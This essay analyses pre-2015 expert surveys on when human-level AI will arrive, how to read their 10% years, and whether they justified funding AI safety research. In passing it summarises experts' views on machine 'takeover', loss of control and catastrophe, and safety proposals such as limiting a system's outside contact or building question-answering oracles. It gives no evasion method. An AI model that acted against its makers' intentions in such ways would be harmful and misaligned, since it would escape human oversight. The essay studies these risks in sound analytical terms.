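# Early-arrival probabilities in expert AI surveys before 2015, and whether they justified funding safety research

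## What the surveys asked and what a median leaves out

In expert surveys on AI timelines, researchers estimate when machines will be able to do most of the work that people do. Researchers have run these surveys since 1972, usually at conferences or by e-mail and often with fewer than a hundred respondents. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, since updated), in the polls from 2009 to 2013 that collected probabilities, the typical respondent gave a 50% chance that such machines would arrive by some year between 2035 and 2050, and a 10% chance that they would arrive by some year in the 2020s. A donor in 2013 who read only the 50% dates could conclude that there was a generation to spare, but one who also read the 10% dates had a harder decision about whether to fund safety research.

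### A forecast as a curve

Nobody can know the year in which such a machine will first exist, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The usual way to draw the result is a cumulative curve, whose height at any year is the forecaster's probability that the machine will exist by then. If T is the unknown year of arrival, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). The curve never falls, because a machine that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2040. It may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the machine might never arrive.

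The curve gives a probability for each year and a year for each probability. The 10% year is the year by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the machine exists, and the 50% and 90% years work the same way. The 50% year is also the median of that one person's forecast, so the machine is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. The chance of arrival between two years is the difference between the curve's heights at those years. The near-term probability mass is the probability of arrival within the next ten or twenty years. For a forecast made in 2013, it is the height of the curve at 2023 or 2033.

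Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013. Each respondent chose a year between 2012 and 5000 for each of the three probabilities, or ticked "never". Respondents were told to assume that science would go on "without major negative disruption", so their answers leave out wars and collapses that might delay progress. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the same kind of question to half of the respondents in a far larger survey. They asked the other half for the probability of arrival within ten years, within twenty, and so on. In principle both questions trace the same curve, but people answer them differently.

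Three answers don't define a full curve, so anyone who wants the chance of arrival by 2030 must fill the gaps by assumption. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, objects that two parameters can match two points exactly but generally not three. In the worst fits he examined, the curve always missed the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% one. Such errors leave the median looking sound but distort the early part of the curve, which is the part that matters to someone worried about early arrival.

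### Two forecasts with one median

Suppose a planner in 2013 has two forecasts, A and B, and both put the probability of human-level AI by 2050 at 50%. The numbers are invented.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% year | 2022 | 2042 |
| 50% year | 2050 | 2050 |
| Chance of arrival by 2028 | 19% | 1% |
| Chance of arrival by 2033 | 26% | 2% |
| Chance of arrival by 2042 | 39% | 10% |

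A's last three rows are interpolated along a straight line between the 10% and 50% years. B's figures for 2028 and 2033 are assumed.

Suppose the planner is considering a research programme that needs fifteen years from the first payment to put usable results in the hands of trained people. If it starts in 2013, it delivers in 2028. Under B, starting in 2018 is nearly as good, because the delay raises the chance that the machine arrives before the results only from 1% to 2%. The planner can spend the money elsewhere, watch the field and decide later. Under A, the same delay raises that chance from 19% to 26%. If the planner waits until 2027, the results come in 2042, and the chance of being too late is 39% under A and 10% under B. The median is 2050 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect these differences.

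The example also shows a limit on what an early 10% year can justify. Under A, there is a 19% chance of arrival before 2028, which is too soon for the programme to help even if it begins at once. The 10% year, 2022, falls well within that lead time. The choice between starting now and starting later therefore depends on the chance that AI arrives late enough for an immediate start to help but too early for a delayed one. The chance of earlier arrival can only justify quicker and cruder work, if any exists.

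*AGI x-risk timelines*, a post on an online forum about effective giving, proposes replacing the median with the 10% year as the headline figure and treating that year as the deadline for preparation. This would help anyone who now plans around the median alone. But it still relies on a single point of the curve, and a planner who treated 2022 as a deadline under A might well give up on a fifteen-year programme that still had about a four-in-five chance of finishing in time.

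In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should use the whole probability curve. He compares an official who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it will not, because the experts also find "no eruption" credible. He also thinks planners cannot wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until the event is close, when only blunt responses remain. Planners who consider only early arrival will undervalue work that brings benefits after many years, such as founding a research field or training students, so Ord does not conclude that everyone should prepare for the earliest dates.

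That argument doesn't depend on anything people have learned about AI since 2013, and versions of it were circulating close to the time. Ord argued in 2014 that some work on existential risk (risk to the survival or the whole future of humanity) is worth more early and some is worth more late. Work that sets a field's direction or helps it grow is better done early, while nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing a distant problem clearly, is a reason to leave other tasks until later. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) suggested that people might be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even though Cotton-Barratt considered those scenarios relatively unlikely. If AI comes late, more people will have worked on the problem by then, so each further piece of work will probably add less, whereas early arrival would leave no later period in which to catch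 up.

### Three figures that look alike

The phrase "10% by 2022" can mean that one person sees a 10% chance of arrival by 2022, that 10% of a group name a date no later than 2022, or that 2022 is the median of the years by which respondents each see a 10% chance. Reports of surveys often confuse these quantities.

One person's probability is the simplest case. A respondent thinks that there is one chance in ten that the machine will exist by 2022.

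The share who name a date comes from polls that ask only *when*. If ten of a hundred experts answer 2022 or earlier, then 10% of the experts expect the machine by 2022, but it does not follow that anyone gives it a 10% chance. The other ninety may think early arrival impossible, or they may all see a 10% chance of it and still give 2050 as their best guess. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear how people interpret a request for a date, and that they may answer with something like their 50% year. If so, a poll of dates contains hardly any information about how likely each expert thinks early arrival is.

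The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to elicit good forecasts, also made this mistake. In 2025 it asked a panel of experts what percentage of the panel would later pick each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, and it first published the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, objected that nobody had asked the experts for a probability, and the institute changed its wording.

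Most of the later surveys report the median of respondents' 10% years. If five respondents give 2018, 2020, 2022, 2040 and 2090, the median is 2022 and the mean is 2038. If the last respondent had written 3000 instead of 2090, the mean would have been 2220 and the median would not have changed. Medians suit such data because nobody can answer with a year in the past, but answers can run very far into the future. Still, the median is the middle respondent's 10% year, not a probability that the group has agreed on. In the example, the median would still be 2022 if the two earliest respondents had both written 2014.

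A funder has to combine many forecasts into one, and the method greatly affects the probability of early arrival. If one expert expects the machine in 2025 and another in 2075, each confident to within five years, averaging their *years* at each probability gives a narrow curve around 2050, with almost no chance of arrival before 2045. Averaging their *probabilities* at each year gives about a 50% chance by 2030. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that averaging years tends to give the narrower curve because averaging probabilities keeps the experts' disagreement as part of the uncertainty. It seems wrong to average that disagreement away when a funder cannot tell which expert is right.

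Probabilities can be averaged in different ways, and the choice matters for small probabilities of early arrival. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average hardly changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%. An alternative is to convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the two odds, take the square root and convert back. This result falls from about 3.2% to about 1.0%. Which method is better depends on whether the expert who wrote 0.1% had grounds for so small a number or was overconfident, and no method of averaging can determine that.

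### What was supposed to arrive

All of this assumes that the respondents had the same event in mind. Müller and Bostrom asked about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which they defined as a machine "that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They wanted a definition based on what the machine can do rather than on a theory of intelligence. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because it provokes resistance, and they coined a new term so that respondents would not connect the questionnaire with any particular camp. Still, one expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work.

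The wordings that AI Impacts has collected from other surveys include a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" (1972), a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation (2009), and an AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming (2011–2012). That last machine might well exist before one that can also nurse, cook and repair roofs. Grace and colleagues kept the name HLMI but defined it more strictly. Unaided machines must be able to accomplish *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone adopts them. A consistent respondent should therefore give Müller and Bostrom's HLMI an earlier year than Grace and colleagues' HLMI, or at least no later one. Different medians in two surveys may reflect different definitions rather than different opinions.

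For a funder, the date of HLMI under any of these definitions is also only a proxy for when AI becomes dangerous. A system that is excellent at programming but very bad at most other professions might already be a threat, and a machine that met one of the definitions might be harmless.

### Safety research in 2013 and its possible funders

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. The fullest review of it from the period is Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), which first appeared as a report in 2013. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at or above the human level across many domains, including unfamiliar ones, and a catastrophic risk as one that could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more. They worry that such systems might act in ways their makers did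 not intend, and they stress that a system need not be hostile to be dangerous, since indifference to human survival could be enough.

They sort the proposed remedies into three groups. The first is measures for society, such as regulation. The second is external constraints on the machine, such as limiting its contact with the outside world. The third is internal design, such as building an "oracle" that only answers questions, or a system that learns what people value instead of following a list of rules. Most of this work was theoretical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, one of the few organisations working on the problem full time, favoured mathematics and formal logic. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, issued a call for proposals that included topics closer to ordinary computer science, such as proving that a program meets its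 specification and keeping meaningful human control over a running system.

Private donors, foundations, public science agencies and the companies building AI could all have paid for such work. Private donors can act on a hunch, but foundations usually have to compare causes. Science agencies rely on reviewers from an established field, and safety research barely existed as a field. Two of its main institutes each had a budget of about $1 million a year. The companies had the engineers, but they also had a commercial interest in building the systems.

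In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the charity evaluator GiveWell gave a reasonable case for waiting. It said that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades off, and that people who could see the problem more clearly might later do the important work and make early efforts redundant. But it also noted that some risks could come sooner and that building a mature research effort might take many years.

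Müller and Bostrom thought that their results were "reason enough to do research". They argued that superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level, was likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity. This argument did not depend on the 10% year. If it is right, the median was enough to justify research, and the early part of the curve adds only urgency. If money could have bought nothing useful in 2013, no 10% year would have been early enough to justify spending it. For a funder between these two positions who was inclined to wait, the question is whether the early part of the experts' curve justified paying for safety research then, whatever the median was. A fair answer can use only what such a funder could have known at the time.

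## Polls without probabilities: Michie in 1972, AI@50 in 2006 and Hanson from 2012

Three of the surveys on AI Impacts' list contain no 10% year because the people who ran them didn't ask for probabilities. In two surveys they asked for a date, and in the third they asked how far research had already come. Readers have to infer any probability of early arrival from those answers.

### Michie's poll and a column that adds up to 62

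In 1972 Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. He asked how many years would pass before machines reached adult human level, and they could answer 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie 1973) presents the results as a graph. Michie warned that such forecasts had no objective basis and that he could only "record samples of subjective opinion".

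Müller and Bostrom later turned the graph into a table, with 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to 62%, which would mean that more than a third of Michie's experts declined to answer, and Michie does not mention this. The 17% is also suspicious, because 11 people out of 67 is 16.4% and 12 is 17.9%, so no whole number of respondents rounds to 17%. The figures make sense as head counts, with 62 people answering and five leaving the question blank.

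Other readings of the poll come close to this. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, reprints the graph and counts 63 respondents. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, used a table, apparently based on the same data, from *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973). He gives three percentages without counts, but for any group of between 50 and 67 people they fit only one set of whole numbers, 16, 19 and 25 out of 60. Müller and Bostrom printed the last two numbers, 19 and 25, with percentage signs.

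| Years until adult human level | Müller and Bostrom's figures, read as people | Share of 62 | Muehlhauser's percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 18 | 29% | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% | 32% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% | 42% |

The difference between 18 and 16 people may only be an error in reading points off a small graph. So between 27% and 29% of respondents named a date no later than 1992, though a reader who trusted the percentage signs would have put the share at 18%. Only one person chose ten years. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, which Grace points out was further off than the median in almost every survey since. But the choices were coarse. Grace says that someone who expected the machine in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Someone who expected it in 30 may likewise have rounded down to 20.

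Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half the respondents called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". He did not report whether those who expected intelligent machines early also worried about a takeover, which a funder would most want to know.

AI Impacts could not establish whether Michie had run the poll himself. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found the questionnaire in the archives. Michie first handed it out in June 1972 at a meeting of ten men from AI research and related industries at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, with one copy for the first day and one for the last. The group listed dangers, including a "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", and proposed research on programs that could understand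 other programs. It then signed a joint conclusion that made no commitments, on the ground that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Powell thinks this reason was disingenuous and had a good deal to do with fear for research budgets. Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of social implications. He also tried to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time failed to find the money and the participants. Michie was therefore already asking for funds in 1973, when he had a poll in which more than a quarter of experts named a date within twenty years. This is a difficulty for the view that early answers alone justify funding.

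### How much probability is 29% of the experts?

Muehlhauser regrets that nobody seems to have asked Michie's respondents how confident they were. Without those answers, the poll sets only very loose limits on the probability they gave to early arrival.

Suppose that each respondent named his or her 50% year. Let s be the share who named a year no later than some date t. Each of those people gives arrival by t a probability of at least one half, and possibly as much as 1. Everyone else gives it less than one half, and possibly nothing. The average probability across the whole group must then satisfy

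s/2 ≤ average probability by t < (1 + s)/2.

With s at 29% and t at 1992, the average lies between 14.5% and 64.5%. The share is sure to equal the average only if those who said twenty years were certain that the machine would exist by 1992 and all the rest were certain that it would not. Even this range could be wrong if some people gave the single most likely year, or a year by which they felt confident the machine would exist, instead of their 50% year.

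The same ticked box can be consistent with very different chances of early arrival, as a forecast by John McCarthy illustrates. McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, was at the Serbelloni meeting. Muehlhauser quotes a 1977 article in which he expected the work to take "five to 500 years". McCarthy did not say how he spread his belief over that range. If each doubling of the time were equally likely, so that arrival between 5 and 10 years away was as probable as arrival between 250 and 500, the 50% year would be 50 years away and the chance of arrival within twenty years would be 30%. If each single year were equally likely, the 50% year would be about 250 years away and the chance of arrival within twenty years would be 3%.

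In Michie's poll the first of these people would tick "50" and the second "more than 50". Both would count among those who did not expect the machine within twenty years, although the first thinks its arrival by then ten times as likely as the second does. If all the respondents had thought like the first, none would have named a date by 1992, even though each gave a 30% probability that the machine would arrive by then. A donor who mistook the share of respondents for the probability would have seen no reason to hurry.

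### AI@50

In 2006 Dartmouth College held the AI@50 conference to mark fifty years since the workshop there that gave artificial intelligence its name. All the workshop's living participants attended, along with graduate students on US military research grants and a few theoreticians. Over three days they answered 39 multiple-choice questions using wireless voting devices. The organisers did not publish the results. Müller, who had attended, later obtained them, and he and Bostrom printed three of the questions in the report on their own poll. In 2013 a donor could have learned the results only by having attended the conference or by asking someone who had.

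One question was about the earliest that machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 6 (5%) chose the next 10 years and 3 (2%) chose 11 to 25 years. Another 14 (11%) chose 26 to 50 years, 50 (41%) chose more than 50 years, and 50 (41%) chose never.

The limits derived above apply here too. Taken as probabilities, the shares give 5% by 2016 and 7% by 2031, which would seem to weaken the case for worrying about early arrival, but the limits for 2031 run from 4% to 54%. Even if all fifty people who chose "never" meant a probability of zero, the upper limit would drop only to 33%, which is still nearly five times the share.

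When so few people name an early date, their share is also more likely to understate than overstate the group's average probability of early arrival, because small doubts about a late date among the other 114 soon outweigh large doubts about an early one among the nine. A respondent who saw a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2060 would have pressed "more than 50 years". The AI@50 results therefore don't contradict the later polls in which the typical year given for a 10% chance fell in the 2020s.

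"The earliest" could mean either the date of first arrival or the earliest date at which arrival was realistically possible. If people took it the second way and answered with something like their 10% year, then 114 of the 123 gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by 2031. The average for the whole group would then have been at most about 17%, and might have been under 1%. That would be respectable evidence for waiting, but the results don't show which way people read the question.

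The "never" votes are hard to interpret as well. Another question asked when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 110 who answered, 27 (25%) chose a date within 25 years, and only 15 said never. If those 110 were all among the 123 who answered the first question, at least 22 people believed both that such understanding would come and that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Perhaps they thought that something like humour or feeling would always be missing. A machine without a sense of humour could still do most jobs and could still be dangerous, so a "never" of this kind should not reassure a funder much.

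The same applies, though less strongly, to Bainbridge's 2005 survey of 26 contributors to reports on converging technologies, few of whom were from AI. Their median date for the ability to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085.

### Hanson's question about the past

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, asked researchers about past progress rather than the future. In 2012 he went back to a conference on uncertainty in AI, where he had old acquaintances, and asked people with twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post he kept adding to until 2017, Hanson gave his own guess as 5 to 10% with no noticeable acceleration, and the first few people he asked roughly agreed.

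Asking about the past has some merit, because researchers know what has happened in their own subfield, while nobody is an expert on what will happen by 2050. AI Impacts suggests that it should also leave less room for optimism about one's own projects. Hanson asked people to judge the subfield as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they couldn't redefine it around whatever had since gone well.

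Converting a fraction to a date requires assuming a constant pace. If a subfield covered a fraction f of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/f years, of which 20/f − 20 remain. For 10%, that is 200 years in total with 180 remaining, and for 5%, it is 400 with 380 remaining. The table applies this formula to the answers Hanson had collected by the end of 2014, as listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The table leaves out Peter Norvig, who mostly agreed with two of the others and gave no figure of his own.

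| Added | Respondent and subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Several conference attendees, mainly probability in AI | 5–10% | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
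| 2013 | Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | Past human level at the start | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese, early visual processing | 5% | 380 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps "a great many centuries", if research continued at current rates. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks AI is still too far off for building a safety field to be useful, and he expects concrete signs of trouble to appear in time for people to deal with them.

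This extrapolation depends almost entirely on the assumption of a steady pace. If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, a steady pace leaves it 380 years to go. If its pace has been doubling every 20 years and continues to do so, it has 68 years to go, and if the pace doubles every ten years, it has 39. Hanson did ask about acceleration, and most of the early respondents who addressed it had noticed none. But a pace that doubles every 20 years makes the second decade only about 40% faster than the first, and respondents could easily miss that difference because nobody can measure the pace. The step from subfields to AI as a whole is no better supported. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but a few subfields might be enough, or the important one might not exist yet.

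The method leaves out the uncertainty around each answer. Taken literally, the extrapolation gives no chance of human-level AI within twenty years, but only because each respondent gave a single number and the calculation treats it as certain. A subfield that covered 10% of the distance in the last twenty years can finish within the next twenty if it moves nine times as fast on average, and one that covered 5% has to move nineteen times as fast. The probability of human-level AI within twenty years is therefore the chance of a speed-up on that scale in the subfields that matter. Hanson evidently thinks this chance is small, because he doubts that AI will come in a few big jumps. He may have been right on the evidence of 2012, but that is his own judgement about how research advances, and his respondents' fractions contain no information about it.

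In 2016 AI Impacts asked a larger group, made up of machine learning researchers, a similar question. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* uses 107 of the answers. Counted from 2020, they implied a median of 36 years to human-level AI, compared with 372 years for Hanson's full list. 67% of the respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating. Hanson objected that he had questioned only people with at least twenty years' experience. Only eight of the 2016 respondents had that much, and their answers implied a median of 142 years. The median was 24 years for the 69 respondents who had been in their subfield for less than ten years.

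Much of the gap therefore comes from who is asked. The newcomers had seen only the recent years, and if progress in those years was unusually fast, they were extrapolating from an unusual period. The veterans were averaging it with the slower years before. Which group is the better guide depends on whether the faster pace lasts, which neither could know. There was also less acceleration to see when Hanson began. Nobody whose answer he had posted by the end of 2013 reported any, and the first people to say that their subfield had sped up in the last few years answered him in 2015 and 2016.

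## Surveys at conferences on general AI and Kruel's interviews, 2009–2012

The earliest survey on AI Impacts' list that contains a 10% year dates from March 2009, when three researchers questioned people at AGI-09, a Washington conference on artificial general intelligence. Another conference poll and a series of e-mail interviews took place between then and 2012. Unlike Michie's poll and AI@50, these surveys gave funders a direct figure for early arrival. But the respondents were small groups, and many of them already took general AI seriously.

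### Twenty-one people at AGI-09

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, used expert elicitation, a method they borrowed from energy and climate research. They modelled their study mainly on a 2006 one by Morgan, Adams and Keith of what climate experts believed about aerosols. In expert elicitation, each expert describes a probability distribution for a quantity that nobody can yet measure. Respondents at AGI-09 gave a best guess of when each of four milestones would be reached, and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of it. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* treats the best guesses as the years by which respondents saw a 50% chance, which seems to fit everyone's answers but one.

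The same three researchers had already published the highlights in a magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). It describes the 21 respondents. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Eight worked for research organisations or companies, and the other two were a non-profit administrator and a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

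Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, give the medians for three of the milestones.

| Milestone | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality scientific work | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The respondents agreed that the fourth milestone, superhuman intelligence, would not come before the others. In the Slashdot news item *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, destinyland counted seven people who expected Nobel-quality work within twenty years and five who expected superhuman intelligence along with it.

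The 50% years in the table are up to fifteen years apart, but the 10% years are identical. Perhaps the respondents thought that any breakthrough early enough to produce one of these abilities would soon produce the rest. Or they may have rounded to 2020, since Sandberg and Bostrom found that people in their own poll typically answered in whole decades. Rounding by four or five years makes a large difference when the date is only eleven years away.

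Respondents disagreed about the order of the first three milestones. One thought the Turing test harder than Nobel-quality science, because a machine would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to pass for a human. Another pointed out that better language processing might get a program through a third-grade exam without giving it a child's intelligence. When some asked which Turing test the researchers meant, they were told to assume a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one. Later lists of surveys give the Turing-test dates, but Nobel-quality science is probably closer to what a safety funder would worry about. The choice between these two milestones changes the 50% year but not the 10% year, which is 2020 for both.

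Baum and colleagues found that respondents disagreed strongly about timing, but even the most pessimistic gave at least a 10% chance that some milestone would be reached within a few decades. This finding is stronger than the medians because it covers every respondent, though for some of them the milestone may have been the third-grade one.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a blog post named after the magazine article, reports that 42% of the respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years. A straight line between the median years for a 10% and a 50% chance puts the probability of this by 2029 at 28%. Treating the share of respondents as the probability would therefore have made early arrival look more likely than the respondents' own estimates did.

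The researchers then asked how the dates would change if general AI received $100 billion a year, although a typing error meant some respondents saw $1 billion. The answers moved by only a few years, partly because many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. In their comments, some feared that so much money would turn scholars into administrators, and several recommended modest grants to groups with different approaches. Goertzel and colleagues think this scepticism was sincere, because the respondents would have gained most from the money. A safety funder could also take it as a warning, since theory about controlling such machines may depend on a few people too. But the respondents were objecting to enormous sums, and safety research had hardly any money in 2009.

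The researchers asked how likely an outcome bad for humanity would be if the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of the 21 participants put the probability above 60% whoever built the machine. Several worried more about the machine itself, and others about the people who would control it. Research on keeping a machine from acting against its makers' intentions would do little to address the second worry. The paper's charts list the participants in the same order for dates and for harm, so a funder could check person by person whether those who expected early machines also feared them, which was not possible with Michie's report.

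### The Oxford poll of January 2011

Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 completed survey forms at the Winter Intelligence conference held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as one "that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked "by what year would you assign a 10%/50%/90% chance" of its development, assuming that no global catastrophe halts progress.

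| | Earliest | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% year | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% year | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% year | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

A quarter of the answers fall at or before the first quartile, and a quarter fall at or after the third. The figures appear to leave out two people who thought such a machine impossible and three who put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%. Counting all five among the latest answers would move the median year given for a 10% chance to 2030 at the latest.

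Relative to how far away their dates were, the respondents disagreed nearly as much about early arrival (the 10% year) as about the median (the 50% year). Counted from 2011, the third quartile is 2.1 times as far away as the first for the 10% year and 2.4 times as far for the 50% year. The middle half of the 10% years spans ten years and that of the 50% years spans forty, mostly because the 10% years are closer.

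Respondents also divided their probability among five kinds of consequence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". The answers peaked at both extremes because many individuals gave a lot of weight to both, not because respondents had split into optimists and pessimists. This pattern helps the case for funding safety research, because someone who answers this way thinks the outcome is still open, and research that made the good extreme even slightly likelier would be worth a great deal. However, nobody asked the respondents whether research could do that.

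Sandberg and Bostrom tested about 120 pairs of answers for correlations, and only three remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In one of the three, respondents with later 10% years gave more probability to neutral consequences, with a correlation of 0.8. People who expected early arrival therefore tended to expect extreme results, whether good or bad. If extremely bad results got a proportionate share of that extra probability, a funder who multiplied the group's typical chance of early arrival by its typical chance of catastrophe would have underestimated the chance of an early catastrophe. But half the 10% years fall within a single decade, and a few very late answers might account for most of the correlation.

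The poll is also relevant to Hanson's view that concrete signs of trouble will appear in time. Sandberg and Bostrom asked for a milestone after which the respondent would expect human-level machines within five years. The replies included rat-level intelligence, a toddler-level machine, victory in an Oxford Union-style debate and a world-beating chess program written by an AI. One person thought the milestone had already passed, and others could not name one. People waiting for a sign would not have agreed on what to look for. Even an agreed sign would have come at most five years before the expected arrival of human-level machines, too late to begin a research programme that needed fifteen.

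Sandberg and Bostrom called their respondents "an already self-selected group" and advised treating the results with great caution. They mentioned that groups visiting the conference presumably shared opinions, in which case the 35 answers would carry less information than 35 independent ones. Only eight respondents worked in AI and robotics. Another eight came from computer science and engineering, six from philosophy, and the rest from fields as distant as literature and business.

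### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel was a member of the online forum LessWrong and had no formal academic affiliation. Starting in 2011, he e-mailed researchers a list of questions about AI and its risks and published their replies. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 interviewees. Only twenty of them gave all three years, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070.

Kruel changed the question partway through his interviews. He first asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", and several researchers replied that the phrase meant little. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, substituted his own test of whether a machine could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. After readers of the forum also complained about the wording, Kruel asked about AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering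 and programming, according to his *Interview series on risks from AI*. The medians therefore probably combine answers about different kinds of machine.

The individual forecasts varied widely. Nilsson gave 2030, 2050 and 2100. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3*, Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, gave 2020, 2030 and 2050. Richard Loosemore, another researcher on general AI, was 90% confident of success by 2025, while Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, did not see even a 10% chance until 2050.

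The missing answers are a more serious problem than the spread. If all seventeen people without a complete set of years had given later 10% years than the other twenty, the median for the whole group would have been the second-latest of the twenty. Some of the seventeen were certainly sceptics, but a missing answer doesn't imply a late one. David Plaisted, a computer scientist in North Carolina, said he had no idea how long it might take, so he had no grounds for ruling out the next twenty years.

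Kruel also asked how likely human extinction was if people built a self-modifying AI without proof that it was safe. Most of his interviewees seem to have found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Peter Gacs said near 1%. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if "our robot masters decide to keep some of us around".

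In the early interviews he went on to ask whether people should work out how to make AI "provably friendly" before attempting general AI, and how much money the risks currently required: less, no more, a little more, much more or vastly more. Hardly anyone else in these years put a funder's question to AI researchers so directly. The replies in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #2* show how loosely opinions about money followed opinions about danger. Nilsson put the chance of extinction by AI this century at only 0.01%, yet he wanted safety work to start at once with "little more" money and to grow as general AI came nearer. This is less odd than it looks, since a 0.01% chance of killing seven billion people amounts to 700,000 expected deaths. Plaisted thought that builders should give robots some kind of ethical system, but the problems of AI seemed so difficult to him that he was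 not worried. Hector Levesque, a Canadian expert on knowledge representation, considered the risk low and said that it was "always important to watch for risks with any technology". Peter Bentley of University College London dismissed the whole subject:

> It's more likely that your pot plant will take over the world.

Readers of the forum thought the questions were loaded, and one doubted that researchers would know what "provably friendly" meant. Kruel then asked a fairer question, which no longer mentioned money: how important was it to research the risks before trying to build such a machine?

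### How far ahead the 10% years lay

The calendar years are easier to compare when counted as years after each survey. The last column gives only a rough estimate of the near-term probability, because it assumes a straight line between the median years for 10% and 50%.

| Survey | What arrives | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, March 2009 | Machine that passes the Turing test | 11 | 31 | 28% |
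| Winter Intelligence, January 2011 | Substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 17 | 39 | 15% |
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | AI as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 13–14 | 23–24 | 34–38% |

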